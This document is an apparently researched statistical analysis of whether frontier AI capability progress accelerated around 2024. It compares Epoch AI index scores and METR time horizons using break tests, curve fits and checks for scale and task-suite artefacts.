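The five oldest records, from Gopher to GPT-4, account for 78% of the hinge's RSS. Without the models from before 2023, the evidence for a bend becomes much stronger, although Epoch says that leaving them out does not substantially change its conclusions. A hinge at the end of February 2024, fitted to the 13 records from GPT-4 onward, has an F of about 41. But GPT-4 is then the only record before the bend. The other twelve lie close to one line that rises by 16 points a year, and GPT-4 is 14 points above that line extended back to March 2023.

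GPT-4 was unusual in leading the index for roughly a year, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), while the second-longest lead, by o1, lasted a little over three months. But GPT-3.5 was also above the line. A steady 16 points a year would put the frontier at about 96 in March 2022, when GPT-3.5 scored 118.6. The early scores are too noisy to give a precise pace for 2022 and 2023, but they make it hard to argue that the recent pace goes back that far.

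### Other estimates of the date and size

Ho and colleagues had already run their break detector on the real index. It also put the break in April 2024, with a slope of 0.352 a year before and 0.689 after on the paper's scale, or roughly 8 and 16 ECI points. The ratio of 1.95 fell just short of the alarm threshold, but that means little because the ratio is uncertain and the detector has a 38% false-alarm rate. The fit uses largely the same benchmark results as Epoch's December analysis, so it is not independent confirmation.

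In a second test, Ho and colleagues forecast frontier scores from the data available at the start of September 2024. They chose that date as the worst possible moment for a forecaster, because the first reasoning models came out that month. A straight line through the earlier frontier scores slightly underestimated the scores of the next year's models.

METR estimated in its first paper on time horizons, in March 2025, that the doubling time had shortened from seven months to four. That is a slope ratio of 1.75, but the faster pace depended on only six models.

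A later LessWrong reanalysis fitted a single line, and then two lines joined at a break date, to the logarithm of METR's time horizons for frontier models. The two-line fit had the lower BIC, and its faster trend began in February or March 2024. When the analyst ran repeated trials with a fifth of the points removed, the median break date was late April. Epoch AI dated the break in METR's data to October 2024 and estimated the speed-up at 40%.

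These dates are about seven months apart, although both analyses used METR's horizons. One possible reason is that the horizons Epoch published with its analysis contain no record between November 2023, when a version of GPT-4 Turbo reached 8.6 minutes, and June 2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 18.7 minutes. If the pace changed between those dates, these records can't show when.

Differences in task difficulty do not explain the apparent speed-up. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems, so progress through that range can look faster than it is. METR's record was in that range before the speed-up, rising from 5.4 minutes in March 2023 to 29.6 minutes in October 2024 and doubling about every eight months. It then doubled every four months, reaching 289 minutes by November 2025, on tasks whose difficulty does increase with length. Correcting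 for the 2-to-30-minute range would make the earlier progress look slower and the later speed-up larger.

Other corrections to the horizons have a smaller effect. In March 2026, METR fixed an error that had inflated its horizon estimates. The fix lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. At a doubling time of four months, 20% is about five weeks of progress. METR (2026) also found that, after it revised its task set, the doubling time over the whole period was still 196 days, although the fit was slightly less linear. Because this is a long-run average, it can stay the same even if the pace changes within the period.

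Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, described a more gradual change, with a doubling time of around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If there had been a single break in early 2024, the figures for 2024 and 2025 would be about the same. But each of those two figures comes from a few noisy models, so the difference between them is weak evidence against a break.

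The agreement between METR's series and the ECI is weaker evidence than it would be if the two measures were independent. Ho and colleagues found that a model's estimated capability explains 85% of the variation in the logarithm of its time horizon. Both measures favor skills that developers have worked hard to improve, so a common cause or a shared measurement flaw could produce a bend in both.

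### Eight curves and four metrics

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared a wider set of curve shapes, fitting eight to each of four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from the coding test WeirdML. In these curves, y is the score and t is the time since the first observation.

| Curve | Formula | Pace of progress |
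| --- | --- | --- |
| Line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Constant for each type, with a possible jump between them |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet, whichever has the lower BIC | Constant, or one change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c·ln t) | Rises more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises by the same amount each year |
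| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p above 1 | Rises at a rate that depends on p |
| Exponential | a + b·e^(ct) | Rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbola | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at t₀ |

Epoch judged the curves by their forecasts, using an expanding window:

1. Fit every curve to the early part of the record, with at least four or five points for each curve.
2. Use each fitted curve to predict the later scores, and record the errors.
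3. Add one more observation to the early part and repeat until the data run out.
4. Average the errors, with forecasts up to six months ahead as the main measure.

The first ECI forecasts used data up to June 2024. The starting points for the other metrics ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML.

This procedure handles overfitting better than comparing RSS does, because an extra parameter that only fits noise usually makes forecasts worse. But the forecasts overlap heavily, so a single surprising AI model affects many of them. For this reason, Epoch also checked the rankings with observations left out.

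On three of the four metrics, separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models had both a one-off jump in performance and a trend two to three times as steep as that of non-reasoning models. Several accelerating curves also did well on each metric, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. On WeirdML, the fourth metric, a single line did best. Epoch suggests that recent training was unlikely to target this test because it allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. WeirdML's early record was also too short to rule out a missed change.

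The success of the split counts for somewhat less because Epoch chose the categories after the fact. A forecaster in June 2024 would not have known that reasoning models were about to appear, let alone that they needed a separate trend line. The test shows that the distinction fits past data well, but it is weaker evidence that anyone could have used it to predict the change.

### Line, jump, bend or curve

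A break test can reject a straight line even when the true trend is smooth, because a hinge resembles any trend that curves in the same direction. If evenly spaced scores follow a quadratic curve, a hinge at the midpoint captures 15/16 of the variation that a straight line misses. A large F-statistic therefore does not show that the pace changed on one date.

Epoch's December analysis left the comparison with a smooth curve for later work, but the comparison can be made with the 17 scores it published. The table below adds two fits. One is a quadratic curve, and the other is a trend that jumps on 12 September 2024, the release date of the first reasoning models, but keeps the same slope. The last column extends each fit to 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.

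| Shape fitted to the 17 scores | RSS | AICc | Forecast for 9 June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Line | 237 | 52.6 | 156.9 |
| Jump in September 2024, same slope | 161 | 49.5 | 156.0 |
| Hinge in April 2024 | 138 | 51.1 | 162.9 |
| Quadratic | 180 | 51.4 | 163.4 |

The simple jump had the best AICc of the four models on the data available in December 2025. It had an advantage because its date came from a known event and did not count as a parameter. Even so, those data gave no good reason to prefer a lasting speed-up to a one-off gain of about 7 points. The hinge and the quadratic had almost the same AICc. The quadratic has no break date to search for, so an ordinary F test applies to it, and its p-value was 5.3%, close to the 4% bound for the hinge.

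The hinge and the quadratic predicted the scores of 2026 models better than the line and the jump did. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in the Epoch AI table of September 2026. The hinge and the quadratic both came within a point of that score, while the line was 5.6 points too low and the jump 6.5. The four records between December 2025 and April 2026 show the same pattern. If 2024 had brought only a jump, the frontier should have kept growing at its old rate afterwards, but it grew faster.

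Adding those five records to the original 17 raises the F statistic for a bend in April 2024 from about 10 to about 21. The later scores come from a refitted version of the index, but the refit lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 0.9 points, so it probably did not cause the increase. The new result is much better evidence against a steady trend than the December result. φ would have to be about 0.5 to make the new result insignificant, going by the inflation factors given earlier.

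The new records do not help distinguish a bend from a curve. The December versions of the hinge and the quadratic differ by only 2 points when extended to the end of 2026, and by 7 points at the end of 2027. Until then, the clearest sign of a curve would be further acceleration after the supposed break.

Epoch AI describes the progress of reasoning models as linear, at 14 points a year for the 13 records from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. Adding a quadratic term does not significantly improve the fit, but the estimated acceleration is very uncertain, at 2.6 points a year each year with a standard error of 2.5. The 17 December scores happen to give the same estimate, with a standard error of 1.2. The 13 records are therefore compatible with both a constant pace and as much acceleration as the full curve implies.

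### What a hyperbola's critical date means

The hyperbola is the most dramatic of the eight curves because it reaches infinity at a finite date, t₀. It describes a process in which the pace grows with the square of the height already reached:

dy/dt = (y − a)²/b

Each time the height above a doubles, progress becomes four times as fast, so the next doubling takes half as long. These doubling times add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity at t₀. Exponential growth never reaches infinity because each doubling takes the same time.

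The date follows from how fast the pace is rising now:

time left until t₀ = 2 × pace ÷ yearly rise in the pace

The quadratic fit to Epoch's 17 scores gives a pace of 11.9 points a year in March 2024, rising by 2.6 points a year each year. A hyperbola with the same pace and rise would reach its critical date about nine years later, in 2033. But the 95% interval for the yearly rise runs from about 0, which gives no critical date, to 5.3, which moves it to early 2029.

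A good hyperbolic fit is evidence that progress has been accelerating, perhaps faster than exponentially. The critical date is only a parameter that fits the curve's bend to the data. It does not estimate when any event will happen, and a small change in recent scores can move it by years.

An infinite score also has no sensible meaning on these scales. On the ECI, it would mean full marks on every benchmark, however hard, and the index stops distinguishing between models long before that point. On METR's scale, it would mean a 50% chance of completing a task of any length. A real process would run short of something, such as chips, data or experiments, before it followed the curve that far.

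METR found that an exponential fitted the time horizons from early 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. That comparison used the horizons themselves, whereas Epoch fitted its hyperbola to their logarithms. METR's data also ended before most of the recent fast growth.

### Were reasoning models the cause?

Reasoning models are the obvious candidate for the cause, but they seem to have arrived too late. OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini on 12 September 2024, five months after the best break date and 24 days after the end of Epoch's 90% interval. The LessWrong reanalysis raised the same difficulty, because several models that did not reason step by step were already on the faster trend in its fit.

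The objection assumes that the trend bent without jumping. The two lines of a hinge must meet. If scores jump and then rise faster, the later line meets the earlier one only when extended backward, which puts the bend before the real change. In Epoch AI's September 2026 trends, for example, the line for reasoning models was 4.7 points above the line for non-reasoning models on 12 September 2024, and it was rising by 7.8 points a year more. Extended backward, the lines meet 4.7/7.8 of a year earlier, in early February 2024. A hinge fitted to records that follow these two lines would put the bend between February and September, depending on when the models came out, so a break date in April is compatible with a change in September.

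Two models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek also provide direct evidence of a jump, which does not depend on dating a break. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 less than four weeks later. Epoch AI estimates that the two had the same pre-training and that R1 used about 18% more computation in total. Yet R1 scored 6.6 points higher on the index, about a year's progress at the pace of non-reasoning models. Google's reasoning model showed a smaller gain, with Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking scoring only 1 point more than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash released the month before.

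The evidence for a difference in pace is weaker than the evidence for a jump. Epoch AI compares 14 points a year for reasoning models with 6 for non-reasoning ones, but the second figure depends heavily on one model, GPT-4. Non-reasoning records rose by only 0.3 points in the year between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then by 11.1 points in the following year, up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Without GPT-4, the other nine records give a pace of 10.8 points a year, and the ratio of the reasoning slope to the non-reasoning slope falls from 2.2 to 1.3.

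Leaving out GPT-4 removes the only record from 2023, so 1.3 is not a better estimate of how much progress sped up. But it suggests that non-reasoning models were also improving quickly during 2024. Reasoning models could then explain the jump in September and part of the later pace, while something else had begun to raise the frontier that spring. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that other developers needed a year to match it, and the fast progress of 2024 includes the last part of that catch-up.

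The labels aren't enough to settle this question, because Epoch treats every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so from March 2025 the split depends only on release date. Both types appear together only in the five and a half months from September 2024 to February 2025.

GPT-4's score may also have changed. Epoch moved the index to a Bayesian model on 4 November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Globaia's dashboard of Epoch's data gives GPT-4 122, compared with 126.2 in the September table, and puts the current frontier at 174. Slopes from different versions of the scale are not directly comparable, so relying on the ratio of 14 to 6 would first require estimating both lines again on the new scores.

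### Compute and reinforcement learning

Faster growth in training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, is a weaker explanation. Ho and colleagues estimated that capability rises by 0.168 units per unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. To explain the change in slope they found, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, the logarithm would need to grow by an extra 2.0 units a year, which multiplies compute's annual growth factor by e², or about 7.4. Compute that had been growing fourfold each year would have had to grow about thirtyfold. Their estimates of the same capability gain for three families of Meta's Llama models range from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the multiplier between 5 and 17.

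Nothing like that appears in the estimates that Epoch AI published beside the time horizons:

| Model | Release | Estimated training compute, operations | 50% time horizon, minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 19 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 0.4 × 10²⁵ | 27 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 50 × 10²⁵ | 110 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 137 |

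GPT-5 used about three times as much training compute as GPT-4, and its horizon was 26 times as long. Grok 4 used far more compute than either but had a shorter horizon than GPT-5. The compute estimates are rough, and GPT-5's ranges from 2 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. But errors of that size would not turn the modest growth from GPT-4 to GPT-5 into a surge large enough to explain the faster progress. The estimates exclude the compute a model uses while answering, which rose sharply with reasoning models and may have contributed.

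Reinforcement learning fits the dates better. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. It works best where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. Developers relied on it to build reasoning models, but they could have applied it to ordinary models earlier. Some commenters on the LessWrong reanalysis suspected that Anthropic had done this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model that more than doubled METR's record horizon in June 2024. That would explain a speed-up that began in the spring, but it is a guess, because Anthropic has not described its training methods in enough detail to check.

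Epoch AI does not try to separate the causes. Developers increased reinforcement learning, gave models more compute for answering and began producing reasoning models within the same few months, so even a break date accurate to the week could not separate their effects. The actual interval for the date covers 17 months. Comparisons between related models, such as the DeepSeek pair, help identify the causes more than a more precise date would.

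The reinforcement-learning explanation also predicts a smaller speed-up on tasks that are hard to check automatically. Kinniment and colleagues added some of these to METR's evaluations in November 2026. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. These results fit the explanation, but they measure how good models are now. Testing whether progress on such tasks sped up in 2024 would require giving the same tasks to models from 2022 and 2023.

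## Does the answer depend on the metric?

Epoch AI found a speed-up on three of its four metrics but not on the fourth, WeirdML. Some disagreement between metrics is unavoidable because steady progress on one scale can look like a speed-up or a slowdown on another.

### The same progress on different scales

Suppose models' ability to answer a certain kind of question rises by one logit a year. Logits measure the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer, so each extra logit multiplies those odds by about 2.7. The fourth column gives the chance of answering five such questions correctly in a row, if the answers are independent.

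| Year | Ability, logits | Accuracy | Five in a row | Odds of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −3 | 5% | 0% | 0.05 |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 0% | 0.14 |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 0.1% | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 3% | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 21% | 2.7 |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 53% | 7.4 |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 78% | 20 |

Although ability rises steadily for six years, accuracy rises by about 11 points a year for the first two years, 23 points a year for the next two, and 11 again for the last two. Someone tracking accuracy would think in year 4 that progress had doubled in pace, and in year 6 that it had halved. The chance of answering five questions in a row correctly barely changes for three years and then rises sharply, while the odds of a correct answer grow faster every year.

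A scale can also hide a real change. Suppose ability has been rising by one logit a year, and the pace doubles to two when accuracy reaches 88%. Accuracy then rises by 10 points in the next year, compared with 15 the year before, so the acceleration looks like a slowdown.

If a scale is a smooth function g of ability, the pace on that scale is the pace of ability multiplied by g′, the steepness of g at that level. So

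measured slope ratio = true slope ratio × (average g′ after the break ÷ average g′ before it)

Stretching or shifting a scale keeps g′ constant, so the ECI's arbitrary units don't affect the ratio of the pace after a break to the pace before it. Any other rescaling changes that ratio, except when both paces are measured right at an abrupt break. Ability is almost the same just before and just after the break, so the two values of g′ cancel and the ratio is the same on every smooth scale. But a frontier series has too few scores near any one date to measure an immediate change, so analysts average over months or years in which ability changes a lot.

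Researchers had a similar argument about abilities that seemed to emerge suddenly once language models became large enough. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps came from the metric. Exact-match scoring gives no credit until every part of a long answer is correct, as in the fourth column above, whereas scores that gave partial credit rose smoothly. However, Du and colleagues (2024) found tasks on which models stayed at chance until their training loss fell below a threshold, even when the metric was continuous. A later paper by Schaeffer and others, cited by Ho and colleagues, found that the choice of metric also affects how well one can predict benchmark results from training compute. A sudden jump on one metric is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in a model, although some jumps remain when the metric is changed.

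### Does capability have a natural scale?

In the invented example, ability is known and the logit scale is correct by assumption. Nobody has such a scale for AI models. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that the lack of one undermines most claims about the pace of AI progress. Measuring pace requires a scale on which one unit represents the same amount of improvement everywhere, as a degree Celsius does for warming. Benchmark scores can usually show which of two models is better, but not by how much.

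The size of the steps on the ECI depends on the logistic curve that links scores to capability. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about equally well, with an R² of 0.868 compared with 0.864 for the logistic curve. The data therefore do not establish that the logistic curve's step sizes are correct.

Lewis regards this as a fairly minor problem because models' ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their simple rank order, so the broad picture hardly depends on the curve. This is less reassuring for a break test, because a trend can bend considerably and still have a correlation that high. For example, a quantity whose growth rate starts at zero and rises steadily has a correlation of 0.97 with a straight line.

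Time horizons have natural units, but how large an advance looks still depends on the scale. Lewis points out that the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6. That upgrade was a larger advance in minutes than all earlier progress combined, but on a logarithmic scale it was 1.3 doublings. Lewis favours the logarithmic scale, partly because the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty.

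Economic measures avoid some of this trouble because people care about money and jobs directly, and Lewis considers them the least bad option. But they don't necessarily move with test scores. While time horizons grew from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from about −20% to about +20%, with many caveats.

Some claims about a break are meaningful even without a natural scale for capability. For example, it is clear what it means to ask whether the length of software task that models can complete has started doubling faster, and the question has an answer. Asking whether intelligence has accelerated is unclear unless someone can justify a scale for it.

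### Could the ECI and time horizons share an artefact?

Progress on both the ECI and METR's time horizons seems to have accelerated in 2024. The LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* uses the ECI as a check on METR, whose tasks are mostly coding, and finds that the rate of progress roughly doubled on both. Lewis suspects that the same distortion affects both measures.

On the ECI, the suspected cause is new benchmarks. Many benchmarks released since 2024 test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which are the strengths of reasoning models, so adding them could make the index favour the newest models. Lewis found that benchmarks from 2024 onward have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones on average, or about twice as steep without Epoch's regularisation, which pulls the slopes toward zero.

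Steeper benchmarks alone would not create a false bend in the ECI trend, because Epoch's equation gives each benchmark its own slope. The mix of skills would also have to change, or the logistic curve would have to be the wrong shape for some benchmarks. Lewis accepts that the steeper slopes are equally consistent with an index that measures capability correctly.

A steady rise in ability could also produce a bend in METR's trend as models move from the suite's short tasks to its longer ones. The shortest quarter of the tasks are mostly single software actions that take seconds, while most of the others are longer projects. If a project is a chain of such actions, success on it rises more abruptly with ability, as in the five-in-a-row column. METR's equation cannot allow for this because it has a separate slope for each model but not for each task. Lewis finds that models' raw scores on the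 suite begin to climb faster at about 25%, close to where the short actions end and the projects begin.

METR gives all its models essentially the same test suite, so the arrival of new tests in 2024 could not have favoured later models in the way Lewis suggests for the ECI. This is one reason to doubt that the same distortion affects both measures.

METR's scale may still exaggerate the bend, because Nguyen and Fithian found that progress between 2 and 30 minutes is easier than it looks. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision of its estimates, GPT-4o had a horizon of only 5 or 6 minutes in May 2024, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 60 minutes in early 2025. If the pace changed in spring 2024, models crossed most of the easy range afterwards, and correcting for it would make the bend smaller. If the change came in October 2024, the date Epoch AI found in METR's earlier figures,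 the correction would make the bend larger, because the record horizon had reached about 30 minutes by then.

### What does their agreement add?

The two measures are built differently. Only METR's relies on human completion times, and none of the 38 benchmarks used in Ho and colleagues' version of the ECI is a METR suite.

The measures are still closely related. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between a model's capability score C and the logarithm of its horizon, with an R² of 0.85:

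time horizon = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For comparison, the median R² was 0.62 among the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. This formula converts the estimated slopes before and after April 2024 into doubling times of 6.4 and 3.3 months. METR's early estimates were seven and four months.

An R² of 0.85 shows that both measures went up but offers little evidence that they changed slope at the same time, because any two quantities that rise over time are correlated. If two measures share only a steady upward trend, and noise makes up 8% of the variance of each, their R² will be about 0.85. A stricter test would remove the trend from each series and check whether models above the trend on one measure are also above it on the other, but only about two dozen models have both scores.

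Both series also rely on the same models, most of which came from a few developers who were working hardest on coding and mathematics. The agreement between the series is good evidence against an error specific to one method, such as an error in METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans or in Epoch's way of combining benchmarks. It does little to rule out a bias toward skills that both measures reward. Together, the series support the claim that progress sped up in coding, mathematics and similar work, but a broader claim needs tests of other skills.

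### How new tasks changed METR's trend

The January 2026 revision shows how much a trend can move when the models stay the same. METR expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, adding 73, removing 15 and altering 53. The number of tasks that take people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31, although METR had measured human times for only five of those. METR also moved its tests from Vivaria, its own evaluation software, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute.

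| Model | Old horizon, minutes | New horizon, minutes | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The revision lowered the early estimates and raised the later ones, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and since 2024 from 109 days to 89. The average doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, but METR kept the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the revision could not affect the earliest part of that trend.

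Progress since 2024 was 1.8 times as fast as the long-run average on METR's old tasks and 2.2 times as fast on its new ones. A break test with an alarm threshold of 2 would therefore have raised an alarm only because the tasks changed. The new tasks also show slower early growth, which makes any later speed-up look larger. In the eight months between the two versions of GPT-4, the horizon grew by 57% on the old tasks but barely changed on the new ones.

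METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It believes the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty and therefore reflect a slightly different trend. The list of models may also explain part of the difference, because METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33. The new suite is probably better, but the old one was not simply wrong, because there are many ways to choose a few hundred software tasks and each has its own trend.

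### Do trends at 50% and 80% success agree?

METR reports that its 50% and 80% horizons have very similar trends. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because both figures come from the same two-parameter curve. Taking logarithms of METR's formula for the 80% horizon gives

ln(80% horizon) = ln(50% horizon) − 1.39/β

The two series can have different breaks only if β varies between models, because they would be parallel if every model had the same β.

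Recent growth estimates differ between the 50% and 80% horizons. *tdko's Shortform* reports that GPT-5 raised the 50% horizon from o3's 92 minutes to 137, a gain of 49%, but raised the 80% horizon only from 20 minutes to 25. From Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon grew by 145% and the 80% horizon by about 40%. A commenter on *METR Time Horizons* thought that growth in the 80% horizon had sped up with the first reasoning models and then returned to its earlier rate after o3. The post's author wanted to see a few more models before drawing that conclusion.

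METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a good reason for that caution. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve assigns almost no probability to such failures, so fitting them makes the curve shallower, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. METR edited the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this made its record strictly better, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to more than 2 hours.

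Small errors in β can change the 80% horizon substantially. If β falls from 1 to 0.8 while the 50% horizon stays the same, the 80% horizon drops by 29%, or half a doubling. When METR tested how well different curves predicted results on task families left out of the fit, a version with a single β for all models did best. Estimating a separate β for each model therefore seems to add more noise than information, and the apparent slowdown at 80% may be part of that noise. Estimating a separate trend for reliability would require a more flexible curve and many more tasks.

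### What happens at the ceiling?

A test cannot measure how capable a model is if the model passes nearly all of it. METR wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated, and none of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. A commenter on *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins* noticed that Opus 4.5 had solved about a quarter of the 2-to-4-hour tasks but about half of the 4-to-16-hour tasks. With so few long tasks, a model's success rate in a given range can depend more on which tasks are included than on how long they are.

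Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the upper limit of what METR could reliably measure in spring 2026. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR added its warning about horizons above 16 hours when it published this estimate in May.

That interval covers 2.7 doublings, or about eleven months of progress at one doubling every four months. Claude Opus 4.6 came out about two months earlier, with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. If that figure is exact, a horizon of 16 hours for Mythos Preview implies a doubling time of nearly five months, while 55 hours implies less than one month. The measurement is therefore consistent with either a slight slowdown or a fourfold acceleration.

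Other measures do not reliably fill the gap, because a close fit within the measured range is a poor guide to values beyond it. *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) fitted horizons to capability scores for 14 reasoning-era models, with an R² of 0.977. It predicted a horizon of about 16 hours for Mythos before METR published its estimate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87 hours for the same model.

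Plotting Mythos Preview at exactly 16 hours treats a lower limit as a measurement. If later models are also plotted at 16 hours, the ceiling will look like a slowdown. Censored regression handles a score of "at least 16 hours" better because it uses the probability that the true value is above 16, so the recorded 16 doesn't pull the trend down if the true value is higher.

Near the ceiling, the choice of method can also make progress look too fast. Reasonable alternatives to METR's curve lower the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%. Errors in estimated task lengths could further inflate the horizon of Opus 4.6, and METR's rough correction lowers it by 25% to 40%. The same correction hardly changes the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. An error that affects only the last few points can easily look like a recent acceleration.

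In November 2026, METR raised the ceiling with a new suite that includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks of about a working week and that horizons double every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. The difference from January's 89-day doubling time does not establish a slowdown, because METR changed the tasks in between.

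### Training, computing budgets and scaffolds

Even on a well-chosen scale below its ceiling, a break can come from how developers prepare a model or how evaluators run it.

Developers may train models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. If they start at one date, scores jump once, but if they do more of it every year, the slope becomes steeper. Ho and colleagues found a gap of 0.12 units, or only about 3 ECI points, between benchmarks that developers report and other benchmarks, and it could easily be chance. By the release of Gemini 3 Pro, the faster pace after April 2024 had added about 12 points to what the old pace would have produced, so a one-off gain of 3 points would explain about a quarter of the total. But comparing the two groups of benchmarks would miss training that improved mathematics or coding in general, because that raises scores on both. Whether such training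 is an artefact or real progress depends on what the analyst wants to measure.

A few tasks can have a large effect on a model's measured horizon, even if no developer has targeted them. METR recalculated its horizons using only tasks it had never made public. Most changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 12 hours to just over 7. Nearly all of the drop came from a handful of public machine-learning problems. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had succeeded 0% of the time and Opus 4.6 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop shows how much a small number of tasks can affect the estimate.

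Reasoning models also improve by using more computation on each answer. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured what models can do without writing out any intermediate steps. GPT-5.5 had a 50% horizon of about three minutes without these steps, and horizons measured this way have doubled about once a year since 2019. They are not comparable with METR's horizons because the tasks differ. Tracking performance on the same tasks with and without written reasoning could show how much of a speed-up depends on the extra steps. Because results depend on computation per answer, an evaluator can also create a break by giving newer models larger budgets, or hide one by keeping a budget that suited older models.

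Scaffolds, the programs that give a model tools and manage its work, raise a similar problem because METR chooses a suitable one for each model. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that most models in its data used the same scaffold, but that METR modified it slightly for o1-preview and o1. Those were among the first reasoning models, so the change came close to the suspected break. METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect gives some idea of how large the effect could be. On the old tasks, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 minutes to 6.0, and Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The gap between them grew from 5.0 doublings to 5.5, which makes progress look 10% faster. On the new tasks, the three models that METR compared had almost the same horizons under both systems, so part of that difference may be chance.

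### How to check a break against the scale

Refitting the index on subsets of benchmarks shows whether a few of them produce the break. Ho and colleagues did this with 100 random subsets and found a median pace of 0.54 units a year, with 95% of the results between 0.43 and 0.64. This suggests the average pace does not depend heavily on which benchmarks are included, but they did not report how the break varied. Random subsets also keep roughly the same mix of skills, so they would not reveal a gradual tilt toward reasoning. Refitting by subject and comparing benchmarks released before 2024 with later ones is more informative. Lewis warns that removing many benchmarks adds so much noise that a real break could disappear. Analysts should therefore report the slope ratio and its interval for every subset, not only whether the break remains significant.

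If every model, old and new, takes the same tasks with the same scaffold and budget, changes in the suite can't explain an apparent break in the trend. When a suite has to change, the evaluator can run both versions on as many models as possible and compare trends through only those models. Mixing versions gives misleading results. From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon doubled 4.7 times on METR's old suite and 5.9 times on the new one. Taking GPT-4's score from the old suite and GPT-5's from the new gives 5.3 doublings, which is wrong for both. Developers retire old models, so evaluators need to test them on new tasks while they still can.

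Some changes of scale do not require a new test. If METR had recruited people who were twice as fast at every task, all the horizons would halve but the doubling time would stay the same. A bias that grows with task length, however, could change the doubling time. ErnestScribbler could not rule out one such bias, which would arise if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people.

For other rescalings, an analyst can calculate how much distortion would remove the break. The slope ratio in Epoch's December fit was 1.85. Progress would have been steady if each point above the level reached in April 2024 represented only 54% as much improvement as a point below it. At the low end of Epoch's interval, where the slope ratio is 1.3, the figure is 77%. Those who doubt the break and those who accept it can then debate whether the scale is that uneven.

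Another test is to compare frontier models with weaker ones. If the scale has a bend, weaker models should seem to speed up when they reach the score at which the frontier did, even if that happens a year or two later. If progress itself changed in 2024, they should speed up at about the same time as the frontier, while their scores are still lower. Small models from the leading developers suit this comparison best, because other developers may adopt a new training method months late. A real change would then reach their models at a later date and a higher score, which would look much like the effect of a bend in the scale.

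## How can a trend be monitored as each new model arrives?

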